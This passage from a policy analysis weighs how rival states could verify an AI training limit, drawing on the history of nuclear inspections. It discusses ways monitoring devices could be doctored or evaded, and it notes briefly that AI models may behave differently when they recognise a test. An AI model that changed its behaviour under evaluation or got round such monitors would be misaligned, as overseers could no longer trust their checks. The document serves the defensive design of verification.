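Companies could lend engineers to the inspectorate for a year or two and keep paying their salaries, which would solve the pay problem. But an AI company would then be paying someone to inspect its competitors. A common fund could pay the engineers instead, and the rules could bar them from inspecting their former employers or working alone. Banning them from returning to the industry for two years would be a stronger safeguard, but an engineer who could have earned $500,000 a year might then lose up to $1 million. Good engineers probably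 wouldn't apply unless the inspectorate made up most of that loss.

Conflicts of interest would do more harm to an inspectorate than to a reciprocal team. B already knows that A's inspectors work for A, so it will limit what they see. An inspectorate, however, depends on both states trusting its neutrality. If one of its inspectors turned out to be negotiating a job with B's largest AI company, A could reasonably question every report that inspector had signed.

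A national team can also borrow specialists without hiring them. Eighteen five-day visits take up only 90 days a year, and under New START each side could list 300 inspectors for its 18 visits. A could keep its best engineers in their normal jobs and send each abroad once or twice a year. If a power reading puzzled them, they could ask their country's laboratories and chip designers about it the same day.

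An inspectorate has to arrange such help with its members. Australia, for example, has supported the IAEA's inspectors with technical expertise for 45 years, according to the Australian Embassy in Vienna's *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). For an AI inspectorate, though, the laboratories with the most relevant knowledge would mostly belong to A and B, the two states it inspects.

### How each plan could fail

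Under a reciprocal plan, A knows at once if B turns a team away at the airport, but a gradual loss of access is harder to spot. Escorts might arrive late or close a few more rooms each time, until inspectors were checking 100 chips a visit instead of 300. Their chance of detecting tampering with 1 per cent of the chips would then have fallen from 95 to 63 per cent, but the two governments could still announce that all 18 visits had taken place. The governments should therefore record how many chips each team asked to see and how many it saw.

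An inspectorate is more likely to run short of money first. The IAEA's members froze its 2026 budget without allowing for inflation, and the agency needs about €51 million in donations for verification work that the regular budget does not cover. By May, members still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of what the agency had billed them for 2025, according to the EU. The EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reports that in June the agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August, and that more than half of its members, including some of the largest contributors, had not paid.

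The OPCW approved 210 industry inspections for 2026, down from 241, though it plans to return to 241 in 2027. *Agenda 10(e)*, by the Indian delegation to the OPCW, argued that the same budget could have paid for all 241. The same proportional cut in the example would lower the chance of reaching the one bad site from 45 to about 39 per cent. Published budgets show this kind of failure before the visits stop.

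An inspectorate with only two members would be even more exposed, because either member could withhold half the inspectorate's income. The OPCW aims to keep a reserve of €8 million to €9 million, little more than a month's spending. A and B could pay a full year's staff and headquarters costs of €18 million in advance. That would be cheap protection against a member withholding money to stop inspections.

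If a state refuses access, an inspectorate may report that it cannot reach a conclusion, as the IAEA did for 2025 about previously declared nuclear material at key sites in Iran. An AI inspectorate would have to tell both governments within days that it could no longer confirm a site's compliance, rather than wait for its annual report, because a training run could take as little as 72 days.

The most worrying failures under either plan would produce clean reports. A hidden data centre would never appear in the reports, and a site that cheated for three years would have about a 17 per cent chance of escaping every visit, even if inspectors recognised every violation they saw.

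Inspectors might also miss things because they were careless, badly trained or hoping for a job with the company. To test for this, auditors could alter 1 per cent of the chips at a few sites, with the host's consent and without telling the inspectors. A team that properly checked 300 chips would find none of the altered ones about one time in 20. If a team found none at two sites in a row, which would happen to a careful team about one time in 400, the auditors would have good reason to investigate its work.

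## Developing inspection tools jointly with a rival

Auditors can use altered chips to test inspectors, but someone also has to test the inspectors' instruments. The worked example relied on sealed devices to record each data centre's computing, and both states trusted the records, but nobody has yet built a device that both Washington and Beijing would trust.

As with network taps, each side would fear that the other's device left things out or copied too much. In arms control engineers' terms, the inspected state "certifies" that the equipment reveals no secrets, and the inspecting party "authenticates" that it reports accurately. These checks conflict because both sides would want to be the last to handle the device before it was used on a Chinese model. China would worry that the Americans had added a transmitter, and the Americans would worry that Chinese engineers had rigged the result.

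Choosing devices at random helps detect tampering. Suppose American engineers build 20 devices, and Chinese engineers randomly pick ten to take apart and install the other ten. If the Americans doctored one, the Chinese have a 50 per cent chance of picking it. The chance of picking at least one rises to 89 per cent if the Americans doctored three and 98 per cent if they doctored five. But random selection gives no protection against a flaw in the design, because every copy has it, and an advanced chip has billions of transistors where one could be hidden. The two states would therefore want to design the device together and keep it simple.

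Some engineers would rather avoid shared chips. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that chips trusted by both sides are probably unworkable, and describes a scheme based on optical splitters instead. A splitter divides the light in a fibre-optic cable into two copies of the same signal, so American and Chinese equipment could each read one. Engineers from both sides would still have to inspect the splitter and guard the room, but the splitter is a piece of glass, which is much easier to check than a processor.

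### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. American negotiators wanted at least seven inspections of suspicious tremors a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept two or three. The treaty they signed left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive verification. An article on the security website War on the Rocks recommends that anyone designing limits on AI study the episode. Better instruments might have narrowed the disagreement over inspections, since seismologists who could tell earthquakes from explosions would have had fewer tremors to investigate.

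Private scientists were the first Americans to put instruments near a Soviet nuclear test site. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan and the American site in Nevada. By July an American team was recording at the first of three Kazakh stations, all within about 200 kilometres of Semipalatinsk. The Soviet Union had paused its tests and wanted to show that others could verify a test ban. The Reagan administration did not want a ban and made it difficult for Soviet scientists to visit Nevada.

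The stations showed that seismic waves lost little strength in the hard rock of Kazakhstan, so sensors could detect quite small explosions there. But when the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during each test.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, and American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Those officials thought that seismic estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, so a reading of 150 kilotons could mean anything from 75 to 300. They preferred CORRTEX, which measured the explosion from close by, while Soviet negotiators preferred seismology. CORRTEX had an error factor of about 1.3, which narrowed the range to roughly 115 to 195 kilotons.

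In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union tried two methods of measuring the yield of a nuclear explosion, using one explosion in each country. The American explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August and the Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, each with a planned yield of between 100 and 150 kilotons. For the first method, the visiting team lowered a cable into a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and instruments recorded how quickly it shortened, which depends on the yield. The host also measured the explosion with its own equipment. For the second method, seismic stations in both countries recorded the explosion from a distance.

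Both methods worked well enough for the governments to include them in a new verification protocol, which they signed in June 1990. The experiment also gave seismologists a Soviet explosion of known size to calibrate their estimates against. Many of them had argued that American officials were overestimating the size of Soviet tests because Kazakh rock carries seismic waves better than Nevada's. The new data supported them and showed that an accusation that had soured relations for years was based partly on these overestimates.

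The 1990 protocol also guarded against doctored equipment. The visiting side had to bring two identical sets, and the host chose one for the measurement and kept the other to examine. The host could also interrupt the cable's signal around the moment of detonation, so that it would not reveal how the bomb worked. American teams never used these procedures on Soviet territory, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last test before the protocol took effect.

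### Measuring a warhead without revealing its design

Inspectors can fairly easily use a cable beside an explosion without learning secrets. Measuring plutonium from a dismantled warhead without revealing secrets is much harder, because the measurements inspectors want would also help them work out the warhead's design. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to find a way for the agency to check plutonium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons.

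The engineers developed an information barrier, equipment that measures something secret and shows inspectors only a yes or a no. The owner places a closed container in a shielded chamber, where detectors measure its neutrons and gamma rays. A computer compares the readings with agreed thresholds, and lights show whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether it exceeds a set amount. If someone opens the chamber during a measurement, the system cuts its own power and loses the readings.

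The designers gave the system two modes so that inspectors could authenticate it. In the open mode, inspectors could test it on unclassified samples and see the full readings, while the secure mode showed them only the lights. AI engineers could similarly let both sides watch a device process a public model before anyone connects it to a secret one. The inspected state might still have built the device to behave differently in the secure mode, so inspectors would need to examine how it switches between modes.

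By 2002 the three parties had prototypes and a draft agreement. Then they ended the initiative, and the IAEA never used the method to inspect either country's plutonium. The engineers had shown that the method was feasible, but neither government still wanted the agreement enough to sign it. Russia's weapons laboratory at Sarov later finished a version of the system, which it demonstrated to American colleagues in 2009.

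Britain and Norway started similar work in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping another country acquire them, so British scientists had to be careful about what they showed the Norwegians. In a 2009 exercise, they swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear-weapon state dismantling a warhead, Britain played the inspectors, and radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium.

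The two countries also designed an information barrier together, using simple electronics that either could build and examine. Their early prototype recognised the cobalt, and they designed later ones to recognise weapons-grade plutonium. The exercises showed that inspectors could follow a sealed object through dismantling without seeing its design. Proving that the object had been a real warhead was harder. Inspectors could have the same trouble with AI if a company sealed an outdated model in a test facility and called it the latest one.

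Britain and Norway are also allies, so neither team had much reason to sabotage the other's equipment. Although the exercises were a good test of the procedures, they did little to test how well those procedures would resist a hostile intelligence service.

### American and Chinese weapons scientists in the 1990s

The United States and China have tried this kind of cooperation once. From the mid-1990s, scientists from the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia met colleagues from China's nuclear weapons academy and related institutes. They discussed how to verify a test ban and how to protect nuclear material from theft. In July 1998, at a research institute near Beijing, they demonstrated a joint system that used cameras, seals and sensors to guard and account for nuclear material.

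The exchanges collapsed the next year. In May 1999 a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing design information about American warheads and described scientific contacts as one way China collected secrets. Los Alamos had already dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist whom investigators suspected of spying for China. Prosecutors never charged Lee with passing secrets to China, and they dropped 58 of the 59 charges they did bring, leaving one for mishandling classified information. American aircraft also bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that May, which Washington called a mistake, so the exchanges might have ended even without the espionage accusations.

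Several American physicists disputed the Cox committee's evidence, but the accusation was enough to end the exchanges. It remains unclear how much China learned from them, if anything. The Chinese side, which had also opened its institutes to Americans, saw its scientists described as spies. The two governments later resumed work on guarding civilian nuclear material and opened a training centre in Beijing in 2016, 17 years after the break.

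An AI programme would be at least as exposed to this kind of accusation. US officials already accuse Chinese companies of copying American models, and one unexplained leak would give opponents in Congress a reason to stop the work.

### Does joint work build trust or follow it?

Dong argues that rivals should cooperate before they rebuild trust, though people often propose the reverse. Dong's reason is that Cold War arms control used seismic sensors, satellites and inspections so that neither side had to rely on the other's good intentions. The 1986 stations fit this view, as the American scientists arrived in Kazakhstan when relations between the governments were still poor.

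But the scientists needed the Soviet government's permission, and got it because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a test ban. The 1988 experiment came after the two leaders had signed the INF Treaty. In the 1990s, years of friendly contact between Chinese and American scientists did not protect their work from politicians who had taken no part in it. Joint work seems to build trust mainly among the people who do it. It can make an agreement easier to reach if leaders already want one, but it achieved little in the Trilateral Initiative because they did not.

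The case for starting early is that the research takes years. If two governments suddenly wanted a training limit after a serious accident, they would have to use whatever tools engineers had already tested.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The research might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose sensitive information or give someone an opportunity to do harm. The paper finds verification especially suitable for cooperation. That seems right for the first two risks, since a device that hashes network traffic does not make any model more capable.

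The last two are more serious. Testing a sealed device means trying to break into it, and a joint team that succeeded with an Nvidia or Huawei chip might have found a way into thousands of ordinary data centres. Each government would then have to trust the other not to use it. The teams could reduce the danger by working on old chips and public models, much as the British and Norwegians used cobalt, but the results would be less convincing when it came to installing the equipment around new chips.

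### AI test rigs and proposals in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies appealed to the US government to help create the ability to slow AI development. People can support creating this ability without agreeing on when to use it. If the US government simply paid American companies to build the inspection tools, Chinese engineers would have the same reasons to distrust those tools as any other American equipment.

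Amodo describes two early test rigs. One, its own single-rack pilot, uses Nvidia H200 chips and combines network taps with repeated computation. The company is also working on power measurements and on ways to prove that nothing is hidden in a computer's memory.

The other rig belongs to Lucid Computing, a start-up that has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team tries to defeat the equipment. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. This is a good arrangement because a company testing its own product has an incentive to choose easy attacks. However, both accounts come from the companies themselves, and neither mentions a Chinese partner.

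Amodo names the Joint Verification Experiment as a template. In a small AI version, which could last 20 days, each country might run a public model on a few racks while the other side measured the work with its own instruments. Before each day began, the host would toss a coin to decide whether to hide a forbidden task among the permitted ones. At the end, the visitors would say on which days they thought the host had cheated. Visitors who guessed would get 15 or more days right only about 2 per cent of the time, so a score that high would suggest that the instruments worked. A low score would also be useful, because both sides would learn of the problem before relying on the instruments in a treaty.

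Export controls might not rule out joint development. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China can buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two countries could therefore in principle build matching racks, though the taps and software might need separate permission. But Bessent also says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because China is developing its own chips. Equipment that worked only with Nvidia chips would therefore miss a growing share of what inspectors in China would have to check.

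Researchers from the two countries are at least writing together. The paper by Shih and colleagues, which the non-profit Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, has 12 Chinese and Western authors. It classifies verification methods and considers how to carry out research and development that both countries would trust. It says finding acceptable arrangements will take more testing and the involvement of public authorities and companies. The paper commits neither government to anything, but a joint text can show officials which ideas experts in both countries are willing to defend in public.

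Dong wants scientists from China and the United States to work with others from Europe and Singapore. They would decide which capabilities to test, what evidence a developer should provide before deployment, and how outsiders could check that evidence without seeing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Dong's proposal for tamper-evident records is part of this plan. Dong adds that AI models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so checks must be continuous rather than end with a single certificate.

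The article also explains why joint design matters to China. Beijing thinks a safety test based on American companies' closed models also serves those companies' interests, and Washington is little reassured by a Chinese safety pledge that outsiders cannot check. A test that both countries helped write would partly address both complaints, though they would still disagree about what it should forbid.

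### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments first discussed AI formally in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to staffing: diplomats and White House officials ran the talks without an institution that had both technical knowledge of AI and authority over it.

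Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. The two countries held their first dialogue in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month the two leaders met in Washington, and their governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November" and China "in November", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

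The incident channel may already exist. Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society said he understood it was running, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report from early October. But six weeks later, public statements still did not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

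Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that, besides their pledge on military AI, they also agreed on "minimum guardrails", but it gives no details. It is unclear whether the promised dialogue took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as set for that month.

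| What the two sides announced | What it covers | How one side could check the other |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel, September | Warnings about serious AI incidents | No method announced |
| AI dialogue, September | Risks, benefits and testing practices | No method announced |
| Military pledge, November | Human involvement in major military action | No method announced |
| "Minimum guardrails", November | Not specified | No method announced |

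None of these announcements includes verification. A state that had a serious accident could decide not to use the channel, and the other state might never learn of it.

The exchange on testing comes closest to joint development of inspection tools. Before Shenzhen, Bessent expected the two sides to share good practice for evaluating advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If they eventually agreed on a test, inspectors could check whether the model in a data centre was the one that had passed it. In July the Carnegie Endowment proposed sharing ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control, and having experts discuss the less sensitive subjects in unofficial meetings.

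But even test methods can be secret. An American executive order from June set up a classified benchmark for models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, partly because publishing the threshold could reveal something about American cyber operations. Asia Society therefore sees chemical, biological and nuclear risks as a more promising starting point, since neither country wants AI to help others make such weapons.

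Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could announce a small joint experiment there without either side having to accept a limit on training. Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve America's lead, so he might find an experiment easier to approve than a rule.

### Two governments or an international body?

For now, a bilateral programme fits what the two leaders say they want. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A two-member programme would also expose secrets to fewer people than an international one, and its engineers would work on the chips and data centres that matter most.

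Each government would first have to decide who would take part. Asia Society finds that the officials who best understand AI testing usually lack power, while those with power lack the expertise. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's main AI testing group, has only voluntary arrangements with companies, and in June the administration reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. China has no body with clear authority to judge the risks of its most advanced models.

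The American nuclear weapons laboratories might be a better choice than they seem. They have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024, and they took part in the 1988 experiment, the Trilateral Initiative and the exchanges with China. But their history with China could make them the hardest choice to defend in Congress.

An international programme might last longer than a bilateral one. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up an international group of seismologists, who worked out how to combine readings from stations around the world. They ran large trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995, a year before countries signed the comprehensive test ban. The group kept working through some of the worst years of the Cold War, and the treaty's monitoring network drew on what the group had learned. But seismologists could share earthquake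 records without revealing secrets, whereas AI engineers would need public models and artificial data to work as openly.

Important countries may leave a joint effort even when many others join. In 2014 the United States helped start an international partnership on verifying nuclear disarmament, and more than 25 countries joined. China and Russia sent observers at first but then stopped taking part. The partnership has continued to run useful exercises, but these cannot show whether China or Russia would accept the results.

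An international laboratory could develop simple taps and meters, test them on public models and publish the designs, so that any country could build and examine its own. American and Chinese teams could then test the equipment on sensitive systems without the other members present. If an inspectorate will eventually use the equipment, the IAEA's part in the Trilateral Initiative suggests that inspectors should help design it from the start, because they will have to vouch for readings they cannot see in full.

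The two groups would also need a rule for security flaws. Two intelligence services in a bilateral programme, or dozens in an international one, might learn about a weakness in a widely used chip before its manufacturer did. The members could agree to tell the manufacturer at once and keep the details from everyone else until it had a fix, but some flaws in silicon cannot be fixed.

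## Extending checks from two AI powers to many states

Engineers can publish one design for a network tap and let every country build it. Reciprocal inspections are harder to spread, because each new member has to make arrangements with all the existing ones. A group of *n* states contains

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs. Two states make one pair, ten make 45, and the 193 members of the United Nations make 18,528.

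Suppose ten states adopt the training limit from the worked example and each inspects each of the others 18 times a year, the rate under New START. That makes 10 × 9 × 18, or 1,620 visits a year. Each state would receive 162 visits, so a new team would arrive every two or three days. If each visit took ten inspectors five days, they would spend a total of 81,000 days in the field each year, more than five times what IAEA staff spent in 2023. The IAEA covered 190 states in 2024 with little more than 3,000 field checks.

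A shared inspectorate that visited each of the ten states 18 times would make only 180 visits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think this helps explain why treaties with many members rely much more on institutions than bilateral treaties do. A neutral secretariat can coordinate hundreds of mutual inspections, which governments would struggle to do on their own.

If only two of the ten members had large data centres to inspect, the total would fall to 2 × 9 × 18, or 324 visits. But each of those two would still receive 162 visits, and their consent matters most.

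### Capping the visits a state must accept

In 1990, 22 NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. To prevent crowding, it capped the total number of inspections each state had to accept. Once the cuts were complete, the yearly cap on visits to declared sites was 15 per cent of the number of military units and depots the state had declared. No country could use more than half of another's quota, and the NATO members agreed among themselves who would go where.

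The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, capped unarmed surveillance flights in a similar way. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, Russia and Belarus 42 between them, and Portugal two. Any member could buy copies of the pictures from any flight, so a country without a suitable aircraft could still see what others had photographed.

International inspectorates also cap inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits yearly inspections of a country's lower-risk plants to three plus 5 per cent of the number it has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 20 such plants might receive four visits, while one with 2,000 would receive no more than 20. Applied to data centres, that formula would cover the smallest share of sites in the countries with the most chips.

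If each state in the group of ten had to accept only 18 visits, the other nine could make two each. A state that visits two of 40 data centres has a 5 per cent chance of reaching the one that is breaking the limit. If the nine went to different sites and shared their reports, their combined chance would be 45 per cent, the same as for a single rival making all 18 visits. But they would have to trust one another's reports, and few governments would rely on a clean report from the inspected state's closest ally.

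Caps made these treaties workable, but the main members still left. Russia suspended the conventional forces treaty in 2007 and left it in 2023. The United States left Open Skies in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021. The remaining Open Skies members can still fly over one another, but most of them joined mainly to observe Russia.

### Peer review by mixed teams

The nine states could send one team of their own experts instead of nine separate teams. The Financial Action Task Force, a group of about 40 members that sets rules against money laundering, works this way. Harack and colleagues give it as an example of "peer certification" that an AI agreement could follow.

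Lawyers, bank supervisors and police officers from several member governments study a country's laws, visit for about two weeks, and rate both the laws and how well they work. All the members discuss their report before adopting it. Through regional partner bodies, the system reaches more than 200 countries and territories. A country that does badly may go on a public list, and banks elsewhere then treat its transactions with more suspicion.

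The United States and China have both accepted such reviews, with reports published in 2016 and 2019 respectively. The 2016 report gave the United States the lowest possible rating for failing to establish who really owned its companies. In 2021 Congress passed a law to fix this, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. So peer review can embarrass a great power into changing its law, though the change may not last.

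Mixed teams could judge whether a country has a competent AI regulator with enough staff and legal power. They would be much less useful for catching a secret training run, because countries usually wait years between reviews and the forbidden run in the worked example takes 72 days.

### Argentina, Brazil and the IAEA

Argentina and Brazil were rivals that found a way to inspect each other while reassuring other countries. Both had secret uranium enrichment programmes under military governments, and both refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered discriminatory. After civilian governments took over, the two presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites. In 1991 the countries created a joint agency, ABACC, to account for all their nuclear material.

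ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. The inspectors come from the two countries' nuclear institutions but work for the joint agency during a mission. Under a four-party agreement in force since 1994, the IAEA also inspects both countries. It can share equipment and visits with ABACC but must reach its own conclusions.

The outside layer protects other countries from the risk that the two rivals might agree to overlook each other's violations, which neither rival has much reason to mention. An AI agreement would need the same protection, because Washington and Beijing could each decide that slightly exceeding a limit suited them, and a third country could not tell from their joint reports.

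A US–China version could start with a small joint agency whose American staff inspected Chinese data centres and whose Chinese staff inspected American ones. An international body could join later and repeat some of the checks. Engineers would have to design the records from the start so that this body could test them, or it would have little to check.

The precedent has limits because Argentina and Brazil had no nuclear weapons aimed at each other and were already becoming friendlier when they set up the agency. Secrecy also remained a problem. In 2004 Brazil screened its new centrifuges at Resende from IAEA inspectors, and the two sides eventually agreed on a partial view.

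### Certifying the national regulator

All these arrangements send foreigners to the sites. Under indirect verification, a national regulator inspects the companies instead, and outsiders check the regulator. In 2023 Robert Trager (a co-author of the Harack report) and other researchers proposed an international AI organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions. It would set standards and judge whether each country had written them into law and was enforcing them. Other countries could refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries or to buy goods made with their AI.

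Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, contrasts this with an agency that would monitor companies and data centres directly, though he sees the two as ends of a spectrum. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty that falls between the two. An international network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, security and company management, and could pause a project if the risks were unacceptable.

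Certification would need far fewer international staff and would be fairly good at catching a regulator that hides many violations, but it would probably miss an isolated one. Suppose a national regulator reports on all 40 of its data centres and the certifiers repeat four of the inspections, chosen at random. If the regulator has hidden violations at ten sites, the certifiers have about a 70 per cent chance of choosing at least one of those sites. If it has hidden a violation at only one site, the chance is 10 per cent.

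Whether certifying regulators is enough depends on who might cheat. If the danger is a reckless company, its government wants to catch it, and the certifiers only need to confirm that the regulator is competent. If the danger is a secret government project, the regulator works for the government that is cheating. In between, local officials may protect a company from their national government. Some Chinese provinces shielded polluting factories until the central government sent its own inspectors, and a local government might do the same for an AI company that brought it jobs and prestige.

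Military computing would be another gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that AI rules across its sample often exempt defence and national security, as the EU's AI Act does. Separate and often unpublished rules cover that work, so outsiders cannot tell whether a country has secret rules or none. A certificate for the civilian regulator would therefore provide no evidence about military data centres.

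### What national checks exist now

The national layer so far consists mostly of government testing bodies. By early 2025, Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies, according to Scholefield and colleagues. These bodies' tests do not certify systems, and the British institute has said that testing cannot yet show with confidence that a system is safe.

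These institutes could still be useful to an inspectorate, because an international team could repeat a sample of their work. Their tests would count as verification only if they measured compliance with a limit that the United States and China had both accepted, and if someone China trusted checked the American testers.

Some governments also have binding rules. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. China requires companies to register generative AI services before offering them to the public, but this rule does not cover models that a company keeps for itself. An international certifier would find regulators in several jurisdictions, but they do not yet enforce a common limit on training.

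### The view from a state with 500 chips

A state might have 500 advanced AI chips, some at a university and the rest at a telephone company, but no AI inspectors or spy satellites. At the speeds in the worked example, its chips would need almost ten years to reach the limit of 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so its neighbours would have little to fear.

Under the stricter draft by Scher and colleagues, the ban on training starts at 10²⁴ operations, which the same 500 chips could reach in 60 days. The draft also requires monitoring any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach the limit, so unmonitored clusters would be too slow to matter much. But the university and the telephone company would both have to declare their machines and let monitors in. A low threshold extends the treaty from the largest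 AI companies to ordinary institutions in most countries.

The state would get something different from each arrangement:

| Arrangement | What it gains | What it gives up or lacks |
|---|---|---|
| US–China reciprocal inspection | Less risk from an AI race, at no cost | It has no vote and may see no reports |
| Capped visits among all members | A right to inspect, and other members' reports | It needs trained inspectors to use the right |
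| Peer review | Places on some of the teams | Foreign experts judge its laws |
| International inspectorate | A vote, and the same findings as larger states | It accepts visits and helps pay for them |
| Certified regulators | Continued access to chips | It has to build a regulator |

Equal inspection rights would be least useful if visits were capped. A state with no qualified inspectors and little intelligence to help it choose a site could make little use of its right to send a team to Shanghai or Virginia. An international inspectorate could train and hire some of that state's engineers, which would also give the state people at home who understood the findings.

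For a state with only 500 chips, building its own regulator would be poor value. Several small states could share one, or ask a larger neighbour's regulator to inspect for them. Using the neighbour's regulator is cheaper but leaves them dependent on that neighbour, much as they would depend on the two powers under a bilateral treaty.

### Lighter terms, and how they can go wrong

The IAEA's exemption for states with little nuclear material, called a small quantities protocol, originally removed the agency's right to inspect them. The 2005 revision restored that right and the states' duty to send a first report on all their nuclear material. States that have or plan a nuclear plant are not eligible for the revised protocol.

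According to the IAEA, 86 states had the revised version by mid-2025. Five states had switched over the previous year. Saudi Arabia, which was building its first research reactor, had given up its protocol altogether.

The IAEA long accepted the old version of the small quantities protocol. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the agency drew conclusions for all 189 states with safeguards agreements in force in 2023. For 2024, the publication's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that it drew none for 15 states with small quantities protocols. Many years after its board's decision, the IAEA would no longer vouch for states it had no right to inspect. The EU has also expressed concern about the gap.

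An AI agreement could offer light terms without creating the same loophole. A state with fewer than 1,000 chips might send a short list once a year and receive a visit every five years. A hundred such states would require only 20 visits a year.

It is harder to notice when a state has outgrown the lighter terms. A nuclear reactor takes years to build, but 10,000 chips can arrive by air in a week. Requiring sellers to report every large shipment would be safer, because the lighter terms would then end when the chips left the factory instead of when the buyer next filed a report. This would still miss chips from smugglers and from sellers outside the agreement.

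### MIRI's coalition led by two powers

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have the most detailed plan for starting with two states. They estimate that a US–China halt that didn't bind other countries would probably hold for only a couple of years before another country caught up, so the two powers would have to bring in others quickly.

The draft treaty makes the United States and China the only initial members of an executive council, whose members fund the regular budget. A technical body does the daily work, but either power can veto its decisions. The body must also give both governments everything it collects, unfiltered, so that each can reach its own conclusions. Other member states can request an inspection or recommend an amendment, but the council does not have to agree.

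A challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole council, so either of the two largest AI powers could block one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 states vote to stop it. The two powers would therefore check each other mostly through shared data and national intelligence, while other states would face something more like an inspectorate run by those two powers.

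Countries would have strong reasons to join. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision, while non-members would lose access to them and might face sanctions. Leaving would be much harder than under past arms treaties, because a state would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its larger chip clusters. The draft permits military strikes, as a last resort, on a project aimed at superintelligence.

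The two powers could agree on such a plan faster than 50 governments could. Scher and colleagues describe a gentler, six-stage path as a possible scenario, not a recommendation. The United States and China would first exchange confidential information about their data centres, and other countries could later report using the same forms. This information sharing could start without anyone accepting the council.

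Many governments would still find the full draft hard to accept. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives five states special status, but the others got seats in the IAEA, help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks. Under the draft, a small state would get access to chips and some protection from superintelligence, but no binding vote on rule changes. It might sign because it needed the chips, then look for a way around the treaty as soon as it could get them elsewhere.

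Some smaller countries could bargain for more. The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan supply machines, memory, materials or finished chips that the two powers need. A country that buys all its chips would have little to bargain with. The draft lets the council add members, and its designers expect that states with specific leverage over AI may get seats. Taiwan would need a separate arrangement because of its status, perhaps like the one that lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear plants.

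### Belfield's staged route and the Alva Myrdal inspectorate

Belfield proposes a five-phase route that starts with national institutions. In the first phase, government AI safety institutes test the most advanced models. They then share methods and data, and international summits turn those methods into common standards. In the fourth phase, an international agency begins checking compliance, first from published documents and later by remote monitoring. Inspectors would enter data centres only in the fifth phase, and then only the largest, perhaps to check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

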